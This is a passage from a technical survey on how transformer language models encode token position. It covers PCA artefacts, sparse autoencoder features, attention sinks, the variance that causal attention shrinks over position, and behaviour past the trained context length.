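The best-understood case is a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a walk of $n$ steps when the number of dimensions is much larger than $n$. Along the $k$-th principal component, the walk follows a cosine

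$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and the component's share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ for long walks. The first component therefore makes half a cycle over the whole walk and contains 61% of the variance. The second makes one full cycle and contains 15%, and the third makes one and a half cycles and contains 7%.

PCA produces these shapes because it finds the directions of greatest spread. In a random walk, nearby points are similar and distant ones differ, so the greatest spread is usually between the beginning and the end. The second component must capture as much of the remaining spread as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, so it goes out and comes back. Each later component reverses direction one more time than the one before it. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about this effect, shows that a five-dimensional walk still looks random in such a plot,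 while a 500-dimensional one becomes a smooth curve that seems to head toward a destination.

The effect also occurs in data other than random walks. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a result by Shinn about neuroscience recordings. If signals are smooth, or are shifted copies of each other, PCA finds oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Positional offsets are likely to produce such components, because the model behaves similarly at adjacent positions, such as 500 and 501.

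This weakens three kinds of evidence that might seem to show a special code for position:

- **A few components contain most of the variance.** The first three components of a random walk contain about 83%, not far below the 90% for GPT-2 small. The first 12 contain about 95%, so an estimated rank of 8 to 13 could also follow from smoothness alone. It doesn't show that a model reserves about ten dimensions for position.
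- **The first component rises or falls steadily with position.** Half a cosine cycle does this too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a walk has a constant drift, the first component picks out the drift once the walk is long enough, so a steady trend can come from either source.
- **Plots of one component against another form elegant curves.** In a random walk, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, and later pairs give more elaborate loops.

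The waves could instead come from gradual changes in the topic and style of the texts, which make the remainders at neighboring positions correlated. Averaging over 100 texts shrinks this variation but leaves it just as smooth. The estimated offsets can therefore follow a smooth curve, which PCA can turn into waves, even if the true offsets are zero. The effect is weaker if the content stays correlated for only a few dozen tokens in passages of several thousand, because the variance then spreads over many components. Repeating the analysis on a second set of texts would show whether the curve comes from position, since a real positional curve would appear again in the same directions.

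A comment on *The purposeful drunkard* suggests shuffling the data many times and checking whether the original principal components explain more variance than those of the shuffled data. For positional offsets, passing this test would show only that neighboring positions resemble each other. A random walk would also pass easily, because shuffling destroys its smoothness. A stricter test would compare the offsets with artificial curves of similar smoothness.

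These objections apply less to learned position embeddings, which are fixed numbers in the model, so the curve is not an accident of sampling. A helix also needs two components with the same frequency, which a plain random walk doesn't have. Such pairs do arise when the similarity of two positions depends only on the distance between them. Wennberg and Henter found that learned embeddings tend to have this property, and that a few components were enough to reproduce it in ALBERT. The waves in these models therefore reflect a real and useful regularity, but they don't show that the model calculates with angles.

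The frequencies in ALBERT are harder to explain by smoothness. The components of a generic smooth curve would be strongest at the lowest frequencies and weaken gradually at higher ones. They would not skip from 1 turn to 5, 15 and 49. At 49 turns over 512 positions, one turn takes only about 10 tokens.

Another test is to analyze twice as many positions and compare the lengths of the waves. The waves in a random walk stretch with the window, so they would become twice as long in tokens, while a component that the model really repeats every 100 tokens would keep that length in any window long enough to contain it. This test would be especially useful for models with RoPE, which have no table of position embeddings to examine.

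### Spirals in state-space models

In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained and compared transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two, each with about 150 million parameters. A state-space model such as Mamba2 reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. In one task, the model received 200 tokens and then a query token, and had to output the position at which that token had appeared. The vocabulary had a separate label for every position, and nothing in the task indicated that label 57 was closer to 58 than to 190. The comparison seems at first to show that transformers don't arrange positions along a curve.

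Pantazopoulos and colleagues then applied PCA to the embeddings of these labels. In Mamba2, the embeddings formed a two-dimensional spiral, with labels for adjacent positions next to each other. The hybrids started with a similar spiral and drifted away from it during training, but adjacent labels stayed close. Transformers showed no such order, whether they used RoPE or no position encoding.

PCA may again explain part of the spiral's exact shape, but it doesn't explain why adjacent labels are close together. The nearest neighbors of a label's embedding belonged to positions much closer to its own in a hybrid than in a transformer. But the task didn't require this order. The RoPE transformer learned the task fastest, while the pure state-space models failed to reach 95% accuracy within 20 million training examples.

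The result provides little evidence about positional offsets, because a label's embedding in the model's vocabulary is the same wherever the label appears. A transformer could have unordered answer labels and still have average activations that change smoothly along the sequence. Testing whether they do would require averaging the activations at each position over many sequences.

### Positional features in sparse autoencoders

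Sparse autoencoders provide evidence of positional directions that doesn't depend on PCA. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active dictionary entries were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. One was stronger later in the text and the other was stronger earlier. An entry can only add a positive multiple of its direction, so a dictionary may need two entries to describe the opposite ends of one positional axis. These autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries for each token. Gao and colleagues thought this probably set the weaker activations of the two entries they found to zero, in which case the remaining activations would not fully measure the offset.

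*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* examines the simplest case, an autoencoder trained on the sum of GPT-2 small's token and position embeddings. The positional part of each activation is known exactly, so researchers can directly compare the autoencoder's positional features with it.

Models track position within the current paragraph and sentence as well as within the whole text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined entries that are active on a large share of tokens. Some followed the distance from the start of the text, and others the distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence. The study counted an entry as positional if its correlation with one of these distances was above 0.4 in absolute value. The entries for sentences and paragraphs were prominent before layer 10, while those for the whole text appeared throughout the model.

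In long texts, the effects of position within a sentence or paragraph should mostly average out of the positional offsets. At position 800, for example, some texts are at the beginning of a sentence and others are in the middle or at the end. But if every text begins at the start of a document, every text also begins with a new sentence and paragraph. The sentences stay roughly aligned for the first few dozen tokens, so the average activation will change as they progress. Part of the offset at early positions may therefore reflect position within the sentence. Computing the offsets from passages cut at random places would test this.

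### The curve in LLaMA-7B

Ning and colleagues used the same method on LLaMA-7B, producing the closest equivalent to the GPT-2 plots for a RoPE model. They scaled the activations to unit length, averaged them over 64 passages and the middle layers, and plotted pairs of the first six principal components. In the plots of earlier components, the first positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later positions. The plots of later components showed only a cloud. So the average activation seems to change quickly at first and then much more slowly, along only a few directions.

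Sampling error could account for much of the cloud. With 64 independent passages, the noise in each average has a norm of about one-eighth of the typical distance between an activation and its positional mean. Averaging over layers removes only some of this noise, because neighboring layers share most of their content. If the true offset barely changed after the first few hundred positions, the estimates would form a similar cloud around a nearly fixed point. A slow drift smaller than the noise would be hard to see in the plots. GPT-2's offsets are large enough for the helix to stand out from similar noise.

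Ning and colleagues also did not subtract the global mean before PCA, in order to preserve the position of the origin. If the global mean is large, the first component mostly points along it and describes what all positions have in common. The number of components with a visible pattern then differs slightly from the number of positional directions.

Ning and colleagues could not tell why the tail forms. RoPE may cause it through its effect on attention. Alternatively, the tail may form because the outputs of attention heads become more alike as they average over more earlier tokens, which could happen without any position encoding.

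## How causal attention makes the mean and variance depend on position

BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vector to the residual stream, so their positional offsets must come from attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The causal mask lets each token average over one more vector than the token before it, which can change the mean and variance of a head's output across texts.

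### Counting tokens with an average

The causal mask alone doesn't create an offset between positions. If a text is one token repeated a thousand times, with no BOS token in front, every attention head averages identical vectors and gets the same result at every position. The MLPs and normalization layers process each token separately, so they can't introduce a difference either. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) proves this for NoPE models. The activations would also be identical with RoPE or ALiBi, because these encodings change only the weights of the average.

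With causal attention, a BOS token is enough to make activations depend on position. The proof in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* uses one coordinate of the embedding, which is 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token. A head that attends equally to all $t$ visible tokens and copies this coordinate outputs exactly $1/t$. This output is the same in every text, so it changes the mean at each position without adding any variance across texts. It falls from 1 at position 1 to 0.1 at position 10 and 0.001 at position 1,000, so most of the change comes early. An MLP can in principle convert $1/t$ into $t$.

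The output of a single attention layer without position encoding can depend on the number of earlier tokens but not on their order. In "A B C" and "B A C", the last token averages over the same three vectors. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains why a second layer removes this limit. After the first layer, the vector for A can contain information about B only if B came before A. The second layer therefore averages over different vectors in the two texts.

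The models that Haviv and colleagues trained do use such information. Their largest NoPE model had a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same architecture with learned position embeddings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Shuffling the tokens before a given token raised the NoPE model's loss at that token from about 4 to 11. The researchers also trained models without a causal mask to fill in missing words, and these had a perplexity of 147 without position encoding and about 4 with it. The position classifiers for the causal NoPE model became less precise later in the sequence, as one would expect if the signal resembles $1/t$.

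But a model needs training to use the mask well. Token embeddings start as small random vectors, and Gelberg and colleagues prove that this keeps attention nearly uniform in a NoPE model. Patterns such as attending to the previous token then develop slowly. In one experiment, they trained a model with RoPE for 14,000 steps, removed RoPE and continued for 2,000 steps. The model matched the loss of one that kept RoPE throughout and did better than one that never had it. RoPE therefore seems to matter more for learning how to use position than for providing position information afterward.

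### The softmax denominator

Although RoPE makes the score between two tokens depend on distance, Ruscio and colleagues point out that the attention weight still depends on absolute position. If we ignore content and write the score at distance $d$ as $f(d)$, the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{f(t-j)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{d=0}^{t-1} e^{f(d)} .$$

The numerator of an attention weight depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with every position. How long the weights keep changing depends on the head. Suppose $e^{f(d)}$ halves with each step back, so the head mostly attends to recent tokens. Its denominator is 1 at the first position, 1.5 at the second and 1.75 at the third, and it approaches 2. The weight on the current token falls from 100% to 52% by the fifth position and barely changes after that. In a head that attends equally to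 all tokens, the denominator keeps growing, and every doubling of the position halves the weights.

To measure the effect, Ruscio and colleagues sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens for each head. They first predicted the attention between the two tokens from the distance alone, with a separate free parameter for every distance. Then they added the two absolute positions as predictors. Their measure of leakage is the resulting increase in the share of variance explained:

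$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{distance + positions}} - R^2_{\text{distance}} .$$

Averaged over heads, position added 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B. The effect is therefore small in a typical head, though it was 0.24 in one Mistral head. In a smaller Llama model, the average was about 0.012 for both ordinary text and random tokens, so changes in content along the text can't be the main cause.

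### What remains without the mask

Leakage can come from the causal mask, which changes the number of terms in the denominator, or from the residual stream, which may already contain positional information that enters the queries and keys. To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from the trained models, so that every token could attend to the whole text and every denominator had the same number of terms. They attributed the remaining leakage to the residual stream. The table shows the remaining leakage as a share of the original, calculated in three ways.

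| Model | All heads together | First five positions only | Average of the layers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 51% | 66% |

The first and last columns are inconsistent. Each layer has the same number of heads, so the share for all heads should lie between the lowest and highest layer shares. In Llama, the layer shares range from 50% to 70%, but the share for all heads is 35%. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. The most reliable result is that Qwen has the smallest share in every column. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's modified RoPE frequencies, but they tested only one model with such modifications.

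Ruscio and colleagues write their regression for the scores before the softmax, where the denominator doesn't appear. If they did measure those scores, removing the mask could affect the result only by changing the activations from which the model computes them. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Behind RoPE* that the mask can make these scores depend on position, even without learned parameters, and that the scores then tend to favor nearby tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the mask matters, but it can't show precisely how much of the effect comes from the denominator. The models were also trained only with the mask, so their activations may be unusual without it.

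With the mask in place, leakage was largest at the start of the text. It averaged 0.25 to 0.31 over the first five positions, 0.07 to 0.08 over the next seven, about 0.03 from there to position 25, and 0.003 over the last 56 positions. One would expect this pattern from a denominator that changes fastest at the beginning.

Most of these measurements used passages of 256 tokens, though one experiment went up to 768 tokens in the first four layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The average leakage was flat up to a length of about 80 tokens and then fell roughly with the square root of the length. Neither experiment can rule out slow changes over thousands of tokens, which heads that attend mainly to the first token could cause.

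### The first token's fixed path

Because the first token attends only to itself, its vector at each layer depends only on its vector at the layer below. If every text starts with BOS, the first token's vector at each layer is therefore the same for every text. Ruscio and colleagues found that by the last layer, the norm of the BOS vector falls from 594 to 248 in Llama-3.2-3B but rises from 265 to 326 in Mistral-7B.

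BOS counts for so much in a head's average because many heads give it most of their attention, which makes it an *attention sink*. Its norm in the middle layers is about 14 times that of later tokens, but this doesn't make it count 14 times as much, because the heads receive a rescaled copy of each vector. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS eight places to the right in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral, the strongest heads gave it more than 90% of their attention there. The sink in these models therefore depends on the token as well as on its position.

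Heads that attend strongly to BOS add similar vectors to the residual stream across texts. Ruscio and colleagues compared head outputs at the 65th position across texts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine similarity was 0.66 for the tenth of heads that attended most to BOS and 0.14 for the tenth that attended least. In Mistral, the figures were 0.49 and 0.06.

This suggests how the positional mean can change in a model with RoPE. Let $b$ be the vector that a head copies from BOS, $m$ the average of what it copies from other tokens, and $\bar a_t$ the average weight on BOS at position $t$. If the weights don't depend on the content of the other tokens, the head's average output is

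$$\bar a_t\, b + (1-\bar a_t)\, m = m + \bar a_t\,(b - m) .$$

As the weight on BOS changes, the average moves along a single direction, $b-m$. If several heads have the same curve $\bar a_t$, their summed contribution also moves along a single direction. A few different curves would produce a positional subspace of only a few dimensions, even with hundreds of heads. This would fit the low rank of the offsets in Llama 2, but no one seems to have tested it.

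The weight on BOS can also drift slowly with position. Suppose BOS scores 9 higher than every other token. Its weight at position $t$ is then $e^9/(e^9 + t - 1)$, which is 97% at position 256, 89% at 1,000, 45% at 10,000 and 7% at 100,000. The weight barely changes over the first 256 tokens, but over a long document the positional mean would move most of the way from $b$ to $m$. A model trained on long texts might learn to counteract this, for example by giving BOS higher scores at later positions.

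Ruscio and colleagues also tested how much the first token contributes to leakage in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's embedding reduced leakage in the first five positions by 40%. But they did this with the causal mask removed, so the first token could attend to later tokens and no longer followed its fixed path. The 40% therefore does not directly measure the path's effect in normal use, and the other 60% has no clear explanation.

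Qwen-2.5 has no BOS token, so its path starts from the first word of the text. In two of its attention heads at layer 5, the identity of that word explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the output along its main direction. Texts that start with different words therefore get different vectors, so the mechanism that changes the mean in Llama can add variance in Qwen.

Several layers of attention increase the influence of early tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this counteracts RoPE's tendency to weaken attention over long distances. With equal attention in a single layer, the first token contributes 1% of the average at position 100. A second layer also receives its content through all the tokens in between. Without residual connections, the first token's share is then

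$$\frac{1}{100}\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1{100}\right) \approx 5.2\% ,$$

while the current token's own share falls to 0.01%. The residual connection keeps the current token's vector from disappearing in this way, but attention still favors tokens that many others have already averaged.

### How averaging reduces variance

The mask also affects the spread of activations over texts, and for this it needs neither BOS nor training. Let $v_1, \dots, v_t$ be one coordinate of the vectors that a head averages. Suppose they are independent and each has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The variances of independent terms add up, so the sum has variance $t\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $t$ divides its variance by $t^2$, which gives

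$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^t v_j\right) = \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{t^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{t} .$$

The standard deviation of the average is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt t$. At position 1,024 it is $\sigma/32$, or about 3% of its value at position 1. Halving it takes four times as many tokens, so most of the absolute decline comes early.

The mean stays at $m$, but it makes up a growing share of the output as position increases. If the squared norm of the mean vector is 1 and the total variance of a single vector is 9, the mean accounts for 10% of the average squared norm at position 1, 50% at position 9 and 90% at position 81. Head outputs for unrelated texts therefore point in more similar directions at later positions.

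Real heads don't give every token the same weight. For weights $a_j$ that add up to one and don't depend on the values, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\sum_j a_j v_j\right) = \sigma^2 \sum_j a_j^2 .$$

The sum of squared weights is $1/t$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single token gets all the attention. Its inverse is the effective number of tokens in the average. A head that divides its attention equally among four tokens has a sum of 1/4, so its output has half the original standard deviation whether it is at position 10 or 10,000. A head that gives 50% to one token and spreads the rest evenly also keeps at least half the standard deviation. A head that copies the previous word or finds a matching name can therefore avoid almost all of the shrinkage.

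A head can stay focused on one token only if that token's score is far enough above the others. If all other scores are equal, a token needs a score 6.9 higher to get half the attention among 1,000 tokens, and 11.5 higher among 100,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* shows that if the highest and lowest scores differ by $\Delta$, no token's weight at position $t$ can exceed $e^\Delta/t$. In the untrained model Pythia-160m, the median difference was about 2, which limits any token to about 1% of the attention at position 1,000. After training, the median was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3. The limit is then more than 20 million divided by $t$, which is too high to prevent a head from focusing on one token at any practical length.

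Focusing on BOS lowers the variance of a head's output, because the BOS vector is the same in every text. If a head gives BOS 60% of its attention and spreads the other 40% evenly over 100 tokens with independent value vectors, the standard deviation of its output is 4% of a single token's. It would be 10% if the head spread all its attention evenly over those 100 tokens.

Correlation between tokens slows the shrinkage or stops it. If every pair of values in a text has correlation $\rho$, because the words share a topic for example, an equal average has variance

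$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{t}\right).$$

With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation never falls below 22% of the original. Correlations build up across layers because the first layer's outputs at neighboring positions average almost the same tokens. With two layers of equally weighted averaging and no residual connections, the final variance is close to $2\sigma^2/t$, twice the variance after a single layer.

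### The first measurements in NoPE models

*Latent Positional Information in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to identify this shrinkage as a source of positional information. It analyzes an untrained NoPE model with 768 dimensions and random input vectors. The model's weights are random and small, so the attention scores are close to zero and attention is almost uniform. In the first layer, each coordinate of the attention output at position $m$ then has variance $d^2\sigma^4/m$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights.

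With $d=768$ and $\sigma=0.02$, the variance falls from 0.094 at the first position to 0.0002 at the 512th. Simulations matched the formula. A classifier could also recover the position from the frozen model's activations, and it did better when the model had more layers. Variance can therefore indicate position without training.

A classifier receives only one vector at a time, so it can't calculate a variance across texts. It can use the variance across the vector's coordinates instead. In this random model, all coordinates behave alike, and the two variances are nearly equal. In a trained model, coordinates can have very different sizes, so one variance can fall without the other falling.

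Chi and colleagues then trained a NoPE model on web text and repeated the measurement over 512 positions. The lowest layer still had nearly uniform attention and a variance that fell with position, but higher layers did not follow the formula. The researchers suggested that these layers rely more on meaning than on position. Heads that learn to select relevant tokens no longer average evenly over all the available tokens.

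### Vanishing variance in Llama

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, studied shrinking variance as a reason models fail on sequences longer than those they trained on. According to their proposition, the variance of any output coordinate of a trained attention module with a fixed query approaches zero as the number of input tokens $N$ grows. The proposition assumes that the tokens are independent draws from the same distribution over a finite vocabulary, and that the vectors the head averages have mean zero.

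The finite vocabulary matters because it limits how far the scores can differ. No token can then keep a fixed share of the attention as the number of tokens grows, so even a head with very unequal weights eventually averages over many tokens. One step of the published proof wrongly treats a sum of non-negative products as averaging to zero, but the conclusion holds by the law of large numbers. If $s$ is the score of a random token and $v$ the vector that the head copies from it, the output approaches

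$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{s}v]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{s}]} .$$

For a fixed query, this limit is a constant, so the variance goes to zero even if the vectors don't have mean zero. In a language model, the query comes from the token at position $t$, which differs from text to text. Different tokens attend to different things, so the limit can vary with the token, and the output can keep some variance at any length.

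Li and colleagues acknowledge that real text violates their assumptions, so they measured the effect in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. For each length, they ran 100 sequences and calculated the standard deviation of one fixed coordinate of the attention output. They used three kinds of input:

- With random tokens and no position encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as $N^{-0.5}$, as the formula for an equal average predicts.
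- With random tokens and the model's usual position encoding, it also fell clearly.
- With consecutive sentences from a long text and the usual encoding, it still fell clearly.

The sentences show that the shrinkage occurs in a trained RoPE model on ordinary text and within its trained context length. But one would expect the shrinkage to be strongest in the first layer, since the incoming vectors contain no context yet. The measurement covers one coordinate in one model and doesn't show that the whole activation shrinks at layer 10. An estimate from 100 sequences also has a typical error of about 7%.

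### Toy tasks with and without LayerNorm

To find out whether the shrinkage causes errors, Li and colleagues trained a simpler model with one layer and one attention head. It had no residual connections, so the MLP received only the attention output. In one task, the model had to retrieve the item with the largest value from a set (argmax retrieval). In the other, it had to find the value for a given key (dictionary lookup). The order of the items didn't matter in either task, so the model needed no position encoding.

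The models were trained on at most 16 items and tested on up to 16,384. One version applied LayerNorm directly to the attention output, which kept the overall spread of the output's coordinates roughly constant as the number of items grew. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 training runs.

| Number of items | Argmax | Argmax with LayerNorm | Lookup | Lookup with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
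| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 256 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 17.8% | 22.4% |

LayerNorm helped consistently, but most of the decline remained. Without it, the variance of the coordinates shrank and their mean drifted, so the MLP received inputs unlike those it had trained on. LayerNorm corrected much of this mismatch, but it could not restore information about the right item once the head had spread its attention over thousands of wrong ones. Individual coordinates also still varied less from input to input.

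Removing LayerNorm's learned scale and shift reduced the benefit in the argmax task from 5.0 to 3.1 percentage points at 4,096 items. Longer training sequences made a much larger difference than normalization. Lookup models trained on up to 256 items reached 77.8% accuracy at 16,384 items without LayerNorm and 82.6% with it.

These results support a causal role for the shrinkage in a model whose MLP receives only the attention output. In a language model, the MLP receives the normalized sum of the attention output and the rest of the residual stream. A weak attention output therefore increases the share of the MLP's input that comes from the current token's own vector, rather than shrinking that input.

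### Similarity between neighboring positions

The variance of an activation is not the only trace that averaging leaves. The outputs at positions 100 and 101 average almost the same tokens, so they should be very similar. For independent vectors with mean zero and equal attention, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $s$ and $t$, with $s<t$, is close to

$$\frac{\sigma^2/t}{(\sigma/\sqrt{s})(\sigma/\sqrt{t})} = \sqrt{\frac{s}{t}} .$$

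The numerator is the covariance of the two averages, which comes from the $s$ tokens they share. The cosine is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 but only 0.5 for positions 100 and 400. Rescaling the vectors doesn't change the cosine, so it still depends on the positions even if a normalization layer makes all norms equal.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) compares this similarity with variance in small NoPE models. The models had six layers and learned tasks such as adding numbers and reversing a string of digits, on inputs of typically 9 to 22 tokens. For each token, Zuo and colleagues took pairs of earlier tokens and measured how often the nearer one had an activation more similar to that token's. The score is about 0.5 for random order and 1 for perfect order. They calculated a corresponding score for the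 variance of each vector's coordinates.

The similarity and variance scores were both at least 0.90 after the first layer of untrained models. In trained models, the similarity score usually stayed higher than the variance score. In the second layer of the model that reversed digits, the similarity score was 0.98 and the variance score was 0.61. In the last layer of a model that reordered numbers, they were 0.76 and 0.43.

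Similarity is the more reliable signal overall, but variance did better in the first layer of three of the four trained models, which agrees with Chi and colleagues' finding that the lowest layer follows the theory. Variance also did better in five of the six layers of the model that located a digit in a string.

Zuo and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict a token's position from either its variance or its cosine similarity to the last token in the sequence. Similarity gave better predictions than variance in almost every layer. A linear probe can't use this similarity because it scores one activation at a time. Changes in the mean and variance of single activations therefore matter more for such a probe, even if the model mainly uses similarity to track position.

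### The whole residual stream

The variance of attention outputs can shrink without a noticeable fall in the variance of the residual stream. The stream also contains the current token's embedding, which varies as much at position 10,000 as at position 10. If the embedding and the attention output $o_t$ are independent, their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_t) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{embedding}) + \operatorname{Var}(o_t) .$$

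The variance of the attention output can fall to zero while the variance of the embeddings stays the same, so how much the total falls depends on their relative size. Chi and colleagues' untrained model is an extreme case. Its embeddings have a variance of only 0.0004 per coordinate, compared with 0.094 for the attention output at the first position, so the total falls about 160-fold over 512 positions. With the same attention outputs and embeddings of variance 1, it would fall by less than 9%.

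In a trained model, the MLPs also add vectors that depend on the current token, and attention heads that focus on a few tokens add vectors that don't shrink at later positions. More context can even increase the variance, because the model can add different information to a passage about law than to one about cooking once there are enough tokens to distinguish them.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* directly measures the spread in trained models. It places different passages of ordinary text after the same prompt and calculates the variance of the residual stream across passages, averaging activations over 16 tokens at a time. It then fits the standard deviation to $t^{-\beta}$, where $t$ is the distance from the end of the prompt. Averaging over independent tokens would give a $\beta$ near 0.5 once $t$ is much larger than the prompt's length. In the Pythia models with 160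 and 410 million parameters, $\beta$ was within 0.08 of zero at every layer in the published tables, over distances of up to 1,920 tokens.

An exponent of 0.08 would still change the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.5 between the first and last points of a 1,024-token measurement. The study's measurements also began after prompts that were often 25 to 30 tokens long, so they exclude the first few positions, where averaging has its largest effect. But they rule out a large, steady decline in these models over the next thousand tokens.

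When the same study changed the prompt but kept the later text fixed, the effect on later activations faded roughly as $t^{-0.6}$ in the deeper layers of trained models. So any one passage loses influence as the text continues, while newer text keeps the total spread roughly constant.

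## What happens past the trained context length

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that in a model with learned position embeddings, table rows past the longest training sequence receive no training signal, so they either keep their random starting values or shrink to zero. Lengthening the table is therefore not enough to let the model handle longer texts. Models with RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding can process longer texts without modification, but their predictions often become much worse. A change in the positional mean is one possible reason.

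### Six versions of one small model

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this explanation in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*. They made six variants of TinyLlama, an open RoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters, giving them different position encodings and attention ranges. They trained each variant on another 50 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then ran it on texts of 8,192 tokens.

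| Position encoding | Tokens within reach of attention | Perplexity past 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | All earlier tokens | Unstable |
| RoPE | All earlier tokens | Unstable |
| ALiBi | All earlier tokens | Unstable |
| None (NoPE) | Last 512 | Unstable |
| None (NoPE) | Last 80 | Stable |
| RoPE | Last 512 | Stable |

For each position past 2,048, the researchers compared the positional mean with those of the first 2,048 positions and recorded the highest cosine similarity. This similarity stayed high in the two variants with stable perplexity and fell quickly in the other four.

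In the variant with an 80-token window, this stability follows from the design. Information can travel at most 80 tokens per layer, and TinyLlama has 22 layers, so an activation can depend only on about the previous 1,760 tokens. Without a position encoding, the model therefore processes position 8,000 exactly like position 2,000, which training already covered. With a 512-token window, information can travel about 11,000 tokens, so the means can keep changing up to position 8,192. They kept changing in the NoPE variant but not in the RoPE variant with the same window. Perhaps the RoPE variant relied less on the positional mean because it had direct information about distances between tokens.

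The cosine is not very sensitive to changes in the offsets here because the positional means include the global mean. Suppose the global mean has norm 10 and the offset at some position has norm 2 and is orthogonal to it. Reversing the offset would still leave a cosine of 0.92 between the old and new positional means. A high cosine therefore doesn't prove that the offsets stayed the same, but a large fall is clear evidence that the means changed.

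### Tracing later means to the first four tokens

After the first layer of these models, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional means. By the seventh layer, the means differed along the whole sequence. Dong and colleagues tested whether the first tokens cause the later differences by removing the positional offset from the vectors that attention heads copy from early tokens. They then compared the positional means after position 256 with the original ones. They repeated the test on three larger RoPE models.

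| Model | Original perplexity | Cosine without offsets of first four tokens | Perplexity | Cosine without offsets of later tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, NoPE | 7.56 | −0.18 | >1,000 | 0.90 | 10.23 |
| TinyLlama, RoPE | 6.06 | 0.17 | >1,000 | 0.99 | 6.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 0.21 | >1,000 | 1.00 | 6.60 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 0.54 | >1,000 | 1.00 | 6.52 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 0.74 | 217 | 1.00 | 7.98 |

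The "later tokens" run from about position 4 to 256 in the TinyLlama models and from 32 to 256 in the others. Removing the offsets of a few initial tokens did far more damage than removing the offsets of more than 200 later tokens.

The evidence is strongest for the NoPE model. Deleting everything that heads copy from the first four tokens, not just the offset, also destroyed the later positional means (cosine −0.16). In the RoPE models, this larger deletion did much less harm than removing the offset alone. TinyLlama had a cosine of 0.84 and a perplexity of 12, and Llama-3-8B had a cosine of 0.75 and a perplexity of 16.

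Attention sinks could explain this odd result. Removing only the offset leaves the global mean in its place, so a head that gives most of its attention to the first token adds a large amount of the global mean, which it would not normally do. The perplexities above 1,000 in RoPE models may therefore come partly from this added vector rather than from the loss of positional information.

The content of the first tokens mattered little in the TinyLlama models, where removing the text-specific part of those tokens' vectors left the cosine above 0.99. This fits the fixed, very large first-token vector that Ruscio and colleagues found in two other RoPE models. The content seems to matter more in Llama-3-8B, where the same removal lowered the cosine to 0.93 and raised perplexity to 17.6.

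### Larger models at twice their trained length

Dong and colleagues also ran two of the larger models, and a NoPE version of TinyLlama that they trained from scratch, on texts twice as long as the training texts. The table shows the cosine with positional means from within the trained length. The last two columns show the attention to the initial tokens, first within the trained length and then in the final quarter of the longer text.

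| Model | Trained length | Perplexity at trained length | Perplexity at twice the length | Cosine | Attention within | Attention in final quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 6.74 | >1,000 | 0.30 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.08 | 102.58 | 0.24 | 68% | 5.6% |
| TinyLlama, NoPE from scratch | 2,048 | 11.75 | 351.49 | 0.71 | 17% | 0.06% |

The positional mean changed greatly in all three models, but the size of the change didn't predict how much perplexity rose. Yi-9B had the lowest cosine but the smallest relative increase in perplexity, about 14-fold. Perplexity rose 30-fold in the NoPE model, although its cosine was much higher.

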